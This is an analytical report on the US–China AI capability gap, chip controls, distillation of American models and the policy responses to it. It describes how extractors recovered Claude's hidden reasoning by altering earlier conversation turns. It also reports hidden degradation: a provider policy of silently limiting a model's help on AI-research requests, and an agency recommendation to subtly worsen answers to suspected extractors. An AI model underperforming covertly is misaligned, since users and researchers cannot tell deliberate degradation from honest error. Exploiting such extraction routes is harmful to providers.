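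The most recent scores suggest a wider gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports late-November scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. On September 1, the best open-weight model trailed by three points, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, which may account for part of the increase from 3 points to 18.

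A few people think the gap has closed. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind over the past year, even as people kept describing China as catching up or winning. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

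### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates of Kimi K3's lag are from the same month, yet one is more than three times the other. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both of which K3 does well, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests, including the research-level maths of FrontierMath, where K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability.

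Cybersecurity shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, but the best American models did so about 20 times.

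Developers also choose which results to publish. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public, PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) and part of ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles).

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
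|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, not public | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond, public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, not public | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public programming test and by 34 on the hidden one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, trails by slightly more on both, 8 points and 37. A simple explanation for both results is that PortBench is harder, so it separates models that score about the same on easier tests. DeepSeek may also have tuned V4 Pro to well-known tests, which would explain part of the difference, but these scores can't show how much.

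Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming skill, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's scores on maths tests were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplies.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at 8 points on the ECI, or four months. It also found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. Eight points equals four months only if the frontier was rising at about 24 points a year in 2026.

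Late in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a difference of 8.7 points. The gap in points has hardly changed, so much of the apparent catch-up since 2025 comes from dividing a similar difference by a faster rate of progress.

Other measures differ on whether the gap is widening. In May, The Decoder noted that the gap was widening on CAISI's chart but roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, the office that writes the chip controls. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Extending past trends, scaling01 finds that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027,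 but never on the ECI.

**Unreleased models.** All these comparisons use release dates or cover only models that the tester could use. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and selected customers got it on April 7. Adding Mythos Preview to the ECI data did not change K3's lag in July, because the lag depends only on when the frontier passed K3's level, and K3 scored far below the estimate for Mythos Preview. For anyone worried about the most powerful models, it is more useful to ask when a Chinese developer will match Mythos. scaling01 expects Moonshot or Z.ai to do so almost nine months after the April date, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months. American developers also spend longer on safety tests before release, which might add another month.

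K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while some of the American models it beat probably have around 1.5 trillion. K3 also tends to write more reasoning to reach the same answer. Test scores don't show either disadvantage. But open-weight models near the top of the Artificial Analysis index cost 30% to 60% as much as the closed ones at list price. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both could solve, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A customer with a fixed budget could reasonably prefer a model that is six months behind.

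This evidence reasonably supports an estimate of a four-to-eight-month lag in general ability in mid-2026. The one-to-two-month estimate applies to a narrower set of skills, though many customers pay for those skills.

### The compute gap

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). That is a ratio of 5.3 to 1.

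The difference between individual companies can be much larger. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. But MiniMax and Zhipu are small compared with Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large cloud businesses and far more chips.

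The largest ratio cited between the US and China is 23 to 1, for private investment in AI ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion), which The Next Web takes from Stanford's report. It is a poor measure of the gap in chips, because the money also pays for many other things.

Epoch AI also estimates how many calculations went into training particular models. Its figures for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

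| Model | Released | Training calculations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Training compute alone is a poor predictor of how good a single model will be. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points more. Grok 4 took well over 100 times as much as K2 Thinking and scored only two points more. K2 Thinking used a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4 and scored far higher, which shows how much everyone's methods had improved in between.

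Over several years, the connection between compute and capability looks closer. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not either. It thinks China is unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two or three years, and that the very large data centres American companies are building could widen it. It is less sure what will happen after that. Tang Jie, whom it describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

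### What lag does the compute gap predict?

A rough calculation shows how much of the catch-up needs a special explanation. According to estimates that CSIS cites, more compute and better algorithms together multiply what a frontier developer can do by 13.8 a year. Suppose a follower has equally good methods but $R$ times less compute. Its models should then match those that the leader was making when the leader's combined resources were $R$ times smaller, which gives

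$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln 13.8}$$

The national ratio of 5.3 predicts a lag of 7.6 months, close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months and CAISI's figure of eight for V4 Pro. On these numbers, chips alone explain the gap, leaving almost nothing to attribute to extraction or unusual efficiency.

The company ratio leads to a different result. A tenfold compute disadvantage predicts a lag of 10.5 months. Z.ai is one of the two companies in Epoch AI's comparison, and its GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. A six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 3.7, so Z.ai did as well as an ordinary developer with at least 2.7 times its compute.

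This arithmetic is only good for orders of magnitude, because the growth rate of 13.8 is an estimate and the spending figures are for 2025, while GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. Still, it shows that people who start from different compute gaps will disagree about how much there is to explain. The severalfold gain that Epoch AI estimates from distillation would account for Z.ai's whole surplus, but so would better engineering or chips left out of the comparison.

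### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

The A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally before October 2023 are still useful, as DeepSeek's V3 showed. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that acted as a front for Huawei and passed them on for its Ascend chips. Weaker Nvidia chips such as the L20 and L2 have remained legal, but sales have been fairly small. Just Security lists stockpiling among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to the controls, but doesn't estimate how much they hold.

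In mid-2025, Mint reported that $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April. A large Malaysian data-centre project for ByteDance cost about $69,000 per chip, presumably including servers and networking. At that price, about 14,000 chips would have entered China in roughly three months.

Prosecutors see only part of the chip smuggling trade. In one American case, two people allegedly sent at least 21 shipments, worth tens of millions of dollars in total, through Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the buyers named in the paperwork. The most specific claim about a leading developer came in February 2026, when a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The official gave no public evidence, and neither did the White House when it later claimed that Moonshot had acquired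 servers with GB300s.

The largest documented quantities of chips are those rented abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's existing hardware had been worth about $100 million. Even if a B200 were no faster than an H800, 36,000 of them could do the calculations for DeepSeek-V3's final training run in a little over three days.

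Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Just Security reports that some developers have physically carried their training data to clusters in the region. Chinese companies tend to keep domestic chips for less demanding work, mainly running finished models. Since November 2026 the rule on overseas data centres has restricted large rentals of this kind, and Ahmed reports that the rental routes in Asia are closing.

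These figures can't be added into a reliable total, because they mix dollars with chips, cover different periods and leave out anything that went undetected. But they are large enough to matter, because both of the other explanations for the catch-up are attempts to explain how so few chips could produce models this good.

Suppose a model is as good as one an ordinary developer would train with 30 units of compute. If its developer has 10 units, extraction and engineering together must account for a factor of 3. If the developer has another 10 units in a Malaysian data centre, extraction and engineering need to account for a factor of only 1.5. By the formula above, doubling a developer's chips shortens its expected lag by 3.2 months. An analyst who doesn't know about the extra chips will attribute those months to something else, such as extraction or engineering.

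The problem is worse for some developers than for others. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its spending is probably better documented than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, and rent for overseas chips would normally appear in its accounts. Hidden chips are therefore a weaker explanation for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek's V4 or Moonshot's K3. Alibaba is especially hard to judge because it rented Nvidia chips abroad and, according to Anthropic, also collected more of Claude's outputs than anyone else.

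ByteDance has plenty of rented chips, and neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have accused it of extraction. If chips were all that mattered, it should lead the Chinese developers. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, as Grok 3 and 4 probably were. This suggests that a large supply of chips is not enough to lead, but doesn't show whether the smaller companies did better because of Claude's outputs or because of their engineers.

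Uncounted chips affect only estimates of how much extraction and engineering contributed to Chinese progress. If DeepSeek had twice as many chips, Anthropic's logs would be just as good evidence of extraction, and multi-head latent attention would save just as much memory. Wildeford and Bearman compare the present to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in making long-range missiles. They worry that distillation makes Chinese developers look more capable of independent work than they are. Smuggled and rented chips can have the same effect.

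### Does extraction multiply chips or add to them?

Suppose an American leader has 100 units of compute and a Chinese follower has 10. Extraction lets the follower do as well as it would have done with 30 units and no help. It might do this by tripling the value of each of the follower's chips, or by adding a fixed 20 units' worth of work already done on the provider's chips. The two effects look the same until tighter controls halve the follower's chips. The table shows the follower's effective compute before and after that cut, along with the lag calculated from the formula.

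| | With 10 units of chips | With 5 units of chips | Effective compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extraction | 10 (10.5 months behind) | 5 (13.7 months) | 50% |
| Extraction triples the value of chips | 30 (5.5 months) | 15 (8.7 months) | 50% |
| Extraction adds 20 units | 30 (5.5 months) | 25 (6.3 months) | 17% |

If extraction multiplies what the follower gets from its own chips, halving those chips sets it back 3.2 months, the same as without extraction. If extraction instead adds to what the chips provide, the same cut sets the follower back less than one month, and chip controls have lost most of their effect.

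The same difference appears if the United States relaxes the controls. Doubling the follower's chips would take it from 30 to 60 if extraction multiplies the value of chips, but only to 40 if extraction adds a fixed amount. So someone who believes extraction multiplies the value of chips should worry more about H200 sales than someone who believes it replaces them.

Real extraction probably does some of both. Write $C$ for the follower's own compute, $m$ for the multiplier and $F$ for the fixed addition. Effective compute is then $mC + F$, and the share of it that depends on the follower's chips is

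$$\frac{mC}{mC + F}$$

With $m = 2$ and $F = 10$, a follower with 10 units again reaches 30. Two-thirds of that depends on its chips, so halving its chips reduces the total by a third.

Epoch AI's figure of "several times" for the gain can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't compare developers with different amounts of compute. How developers use outputs is a better guide.

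**Uses with a mostly fixed benefit.** A developer that extracted a set of example answers for fine-tuning, like the OpenThoughts team's, would save the same number of chip-hours whether it owned a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The same is true of a small model with one narrow job, such as recognising faces in a street camera, because it can get nearly everything it needs from a teacher model and takes little compute to train.

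Some uses of distillation mostly multiply what a developer gets from its own compute. Good examples at the start of reinforcement learning (RL) raise the share of attempts that teach the model something, but a developer with half the chips can still make only half as many attempts. Tasks and practice environments written by Claude have no effect until the developer's model attempts them. Filtering pre-training text has a similar multiplying effect, because cleaner text makes each hour of training more productive. Claude's help with research on model architecture, which Anthropic says Alibaba used, also makes training more productive.

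Grading falls in between, because the provider's chips grade attempts that the developer's chips must first produce, usually at greater cost.

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggest that example answers behave like a fixed addition. They helped a 32-billion-parameter model a great deal and apparently did little for one with 671 billion, whereas a multiplier would have helped both equally. Similarly, a fixed 20 units would triple the effective compute of a developer with 10 units but add only a fifth for one with 100. This evidence doesn't cover tasks or environments, and it is thin because the large model was already near the top of the maths test.

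As RL takes up more of the training compute, the multiplying uses probably matter more to the leading developers. Chip controls should then remain mostly effective against companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, but do little to stop small, specialised models. This is an inference from how training works, because nobody has published an experiment that gives the same outputs to developers with different amounts of compute.

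Even in the adding case, a follower needs chips to train a model on the outputs it extracts, so the 20 units are available only to a developer that already has enough compute to use them. Training also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a developer that instantly understood a rival's new method might still need about three months to train a model with it, while the rival moved on. With half the chips, the same training run would take six months. Extraction can shorten parts of the process, but a large run on few chips would still be slow.

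### Chips for serving users

Outputs collected from other models help developers train a model but do almost nothing to help them run it. In mid-2025, Mint reported that Chinese developers felt the chip shortage most when serving users. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2, the company acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Mint also claimed that the best-funded Chinese developers were still starting training runs comparable in scale to Western ones, though Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking don't support this.

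Models have grown since then. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 TB, so just holding them would take twenty H800s, with almost no memory left for users' text. Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 or more chips. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300s, and more to handle heavy traffic. A developer needs many such groups of chips to serve millions of people at once.

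To add serving to the two cases, suppose the leader and the follower each use half their chips for training and half for serving. The leader has 50 units for each purpose and the follower has 5. Extraction raises the follower's effective training compute from 5 to 15, which shrinks its training disadvantage from tenfold to 3.3-fold. Its serving disadvantage is still tenfold.

The follower could move chips from training to serving, but how much effective training compute it would lose depends on how extraction works. Suppose it moves 3 units, leaving 8 for serving and 2 for training. If extraction triples the value of training chips, effective training compute falls from 15 to 6. If extraction adds a fixed 10 units, it falls from 15 to only 12. Extraction can therefore free chips for serving users only to the extent that it replaces training compute instead of multiplying it.

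Developers can also stretch their serving capacity by distilling a large model into a smaller one that needs fewer chips per user, though this lowers quality somewhat. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than the best one of any size, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Alibaba suffered less from the shortage because it has its own cloud business and its main open-weight model in mid-2025 was about a quarter of the size of Kimi K2.

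Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude. This is the one kind of misuse that supplies serving capacity, but Moonshot passed on only about 30,000 requests a day.

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on their own chips, including American companies that have no chip shortage. The model can then become popular without making its developer much money. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed models earned 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open-weight models may have earned more since, but a developer that gives its model away has less income for buying or renting chips.

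Serving capacity also affects who builds the next model. Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments, and each copy they run needs chips. A follower that copied the leader's model perfectly but had a tenth of the leader's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that using AI this way sped up research by an amount that was perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

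## What happens when access to outputs and chips is cut

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began to lose access to the outputs of American models and to American chips at almost the same time, which is the nearest thing so far to a test of how much they depend on each. Anthropic tightened its protections against extraction between late August and October. On November 19 the United States began requiring licences for chips that go to overseas data centres with large Chinese customers. A week later Reuters reported that Chinese models were running late.

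### The delays of November 2026

The Reuters report, which The Business Times carried on November 26, describes delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One source said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distill from. It usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access.

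If distilling Claude and GPT explains most of the catch-up, losing access to them should delay the accused companies' next models, even if the companies switch to other teacher models. If the companies advance mainly through their own work, switching should cause little delay. If chips matter most, serious delays should come only when the companies lose access to overseas data centres.

The report counts against the idea that American outputs hardly matter, and against Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came from its architecture, since a company that gained nothing from Claude would not slow down without it. Moonshot's change of teachers fits Lambert's argument that one teacher can often replace another. But Moonshot still chose American models, although it could have used good Chinese open-weight models for free. It may not have needed fraudulent accounts for all of this, since Caixin Global,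 a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on August 10. Reuters' source didn't say which of Meta's models Moonshot was using.

The forecast about release intervals is the strongest sign that chips still matter. The source said computing capacity available in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad. Moonshot's search for more capacity also suggests that it still needs advanced chips. It has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

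This evidence is inconclusive because each claim about causes comes from a single anonymous source, and people close to a company that has missed a date may prefer to blame the US government rather than the company's engineers. Moonshot hasn't visibly missed a date. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next major model isn't due until about January 2027.

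Z.ai's delay could also have ordinary causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and an increase that large can itself cause problems. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai had less reason to hurry GLM-5.5.

The chip rule can hardly explain a model that was already due in November, because data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February to get licences. The rule may have affected new capacity sooner. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. But the long delays that people attribute to the rule are still predictions.

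The most recent account, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (December 3, 2026), reports no new delays. In it, Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, suggests how to distinguish the effects of the two restrictions. He expects safeguards against distillation to slow the smaller releases between flagships, which depend on post-training (everything after pre-training), and the chip rule to affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. The events of November only partly match this. Safeguards should have slowed GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, but it came out. Reuters' source also partly blamed safeguards for the delay of GLM-5.5, even though that model needs a large pre-training run. Z.ai may have had enough stored data for the smaller model, or the source may have been wrong about the cause.

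Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. If Triolo is right, the rule should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba most. Both are also accused of heavy extraction, so it would be hard to tell what caused a slowdown at either company.

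### Identity checks and shared warnings

Providers can try to deny extractors access, recognise them once they have it, or make what they collect less useful. Resellers can disguise a customer's identity and location, but they can't hide the text of a request, because the model has to process it.

Stricter identity checks raise the price of a fraudulent account. AI News recommends them especially for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which are often used to gain access fraudulently. Extra paperwork also burdens these customers most, since a student or a two-person company may have few documents to prove who they are. The checks don't end the resale of access. CNAS found that one large reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

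Detection has a different drawback. Because extractors are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to extractors, and a detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 999 innocent accounts, more than ten for each extractor it catches. These numbers are invented, but any detector that looks for something rare has this problem. A provider that bans every flagged account will lose many honest customers, so it has to combine several clues before it acts.

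Providers can also get clues from each other's warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about extraction by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. CNAS wants a larger industry forum, modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist content. Members would convert suspicious prompts into short codes, called hashes, which they could compare without sharing the text. Matching hashes at several companies would suggest a single campaign that no company could fully see on its own.

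Competitors may be slow to share information because they worry about antitrust claims, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers. CNAS thinks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could resolve much of the doubt with joint guidance. In a June 5 memorandum, the White House also told agencies to build partnerships with companies against distillation, Caixin Global reports. CNAS would build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but xAI was not a member in June. Such gaps would matter because extraction can quickly shift to whichever provider is easiest to target, as Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta shows.

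### Hiding and altering outputs

Anthropic's main new defence protects Claude's encrypted reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a way to recover. One common trick was to alter the earlier parts of a conversation before sending the reasoning back to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a piece of reasoning have changed. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This makes it harder for extractors to continue from a new account after a ban.

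The check applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026, where Anthropic sees the most extraction, and to every account on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also causes problems for honest developers. Programs that run long tasks often shorten the earlier conversation to save space, add reminders, or change tools midway, and any of these changes can now cause errors. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, but Claude then continues without it and may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has built replacements for the common cases, some of which are still in testing.

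Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate of a 90 to 99% cut in extracted data, but even that could leave a useful amount. A cut of that size would leave between 1.9 million and 19 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in its September report. By comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Not every exchange produces a usable example, and those that remain may be worth less if they no longer include the full reasoning. The true reduction may also be smaller than estimated, because Anthropic can't count extraction it fails to notice.

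According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further in their September advisory, recommending that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected extractors to make them less useful as training data. Extractors know to try something else when they are refused, but they may train on answers that are only slightly worse.

An innocent customer won't notice the alteration either. In June, Anthropic faced an outcry over a related practice. The documentation for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, recounts that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. In a statement he quotes, the company said that visible safeguards take time to build because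 users can probe them, so they have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. That is an advantage, but when limits are hidden, a researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider degraded it on purpose. The same objection applies to the agencies' advice three months later.

### Keeping the strongest models private

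A provider can completely prevent others from extracting its model by not selling access to it, or by offering it only inside its own products. Interconnects raises the second option but doubts that any leading developer will give up its API soon, because other businesses build on it. A provider that withholds a model also loses income that would help pay for the next one, and honest customers and outside researchers can't use the model.

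How much withholding the strongest model would slow Chinese developers depends on whether they need the best teacher. The large campaigns in Anthropic's September report mostly used models below the strongest, though Fable 5 was available for only the last few months the report covers. If those weaker models remain on sale, withholding the strongest one mainly protects abilities that only it has, such as Mythos's skill in cybersecurity. In Interconnected, Kevin Xu argues that limited releases would change little, because not every Chinese developer needs distillation as a shortcut.

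### What the law already covers

Extraction usually breaches a provider's terms of service, but it is harder to show that it is theft. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines copyright, patent and trade secret law. Copyright doesn't fit, because an AI system can't be an author and extraction doesn't copy the provider's code. Patents don't fit either, because training on a model's answers doesn't reproduce a patented method. Ordinary answers aren't trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them.

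Sokhansanj said in July that the trade-secret argument would be different if extractors had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. That seems to strengthen a trade-secret claim over the hidden reasoning, but not one over ordinary answers. IAPS thinks the capabilities extracted from a model could together count as a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a novel interpretation.

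Computer-fraud law may fit better, because it concerns how people gain access. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as covering access that someone was not entitled to, not misuse of access they had. Breaking the terms of service is therefore generally not enough to violate it. But if a provider closes a company's account and the company returns under a false identity, Sokhansanj thinks the law could apply. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud.

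Enforcement is also a problem. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies have preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

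Export law also leaves a gap. According to CNAS, BIS does not treat cloud computing or answers from an API as items under its export rules. BIS can require a licence to sell chips to a company by putting it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, but that may not stop an American provider from answering the company's requests. A listing did not stop extraction by Z.ai. It was already on the list by July 2025, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, and a year later Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges from the company in 17 days. The November chip rule avoids the gap by regulating the chips that go into a data centre, but that approach doesn't work for a model running in the United States. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access.

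### Bills and sanctions

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Make officials decide whether to blacklist extractors, and authorise sanctions | House committee approved it on April 22; not law in mid-November |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Require blacklisting and sanctions unless the president waives them | In a Senate committee since August 5 |
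| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards | In a House committee since October 22 |
| Entity List additions for distillation | Require licences for exports to the listed companies | None by mid-October |
| Emergency order on distillation | Bar American companies from serving named extractors | CNAS proposal |

The House bill, from Republican Bill Huizenga, won a unanimous committee vote. On November 15, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for it to pass. The Senate bill comes from Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim, with two co-sponsors. govinfo's public entry, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the bill's referral to the Banking Committee. The third bill, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill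 Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, carries no penalties.

The sponsors' announcement, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), says the Act would "authorize" export controls and sanctions. The bill itself, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require them. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify extractors and "shall" add them to the Entity List within 210 days. The president "shall" freeze their American assets unless he certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

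The Act also defines extraction broadly. It sets no minimum scale and includes any training on a closed model's outputs that the provider's terms forbid, even through a genuine account. It applies to foreigners anywhere. On a literal reading, a Canadian student who fine-tuned a small model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would be covered, though the Commerce Department would be unlikely to pursue the case. The Act does not cover American companies, so it would not apply to xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. This would give the Chinese government's complaint about double standards a basis in American law.

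The executive branch could act without Congress but has mostly held back. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the executive branch had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. On November 23 it listed an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six other companies, but the reason it gave was the risk that they would divert chips. The Chinese state outlet Global Times reports in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that the notice gave no specific violation by the subsidiary and that Alibaba denies diverting chips.

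Even for chips, the effect of a listing depends on its details. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that BIS presumes it will refuse licences to listed companies, but a listing covers many foreign-made goods only if BIS adds a further designation. BIS did not add one for the seven companies. Separate rules still cover the most advanced chips wherever they are made.

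Sanctions would go further, because they affect payments and every American business partner. CNAS would start with the resellers, bar American companies from serving the accused developers, and freeze the developers' assets only if they continued distilling. IAPS suggests using a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets, under which the government made its first designations in February 2026. Applying that law to distillation depends on the novel reading of trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

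### Lawful research and open-weight models

Restricting access to model outputs has already made researchers' work harder. Google used to show the reasoning of its Gemini models, and prominent early research on reasoning models built on it, according to Interconnects. Google then hid the reasoning, probably to prevent distillation. Outsiders now can't run the most accurate tests of whether another model learned from Gemini, which makes distillation harder to prove.

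Open-weight developers could lose more, since many of them train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Sokhansanj notes that Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's campaign against extraction, has called lawful distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. On July 24, Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised extraction. The signatories sell chips and servers or publish and host open models, so they have a commercial interest in loose rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in strict ones.

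The Senate bill excludes training that a provider permits. This protects an American start-up that distils an open-weight model under its licence, but it also lets each provider decide what to permit. Sokhansanj objects to this kind of power because the leading developers trained their own models on other people's writing, and a broad right to stop others from learning from those models would concentrate the industry further. Sokhansanj wants the law to target people who use false identities or evade bans, which would leave open research alone.

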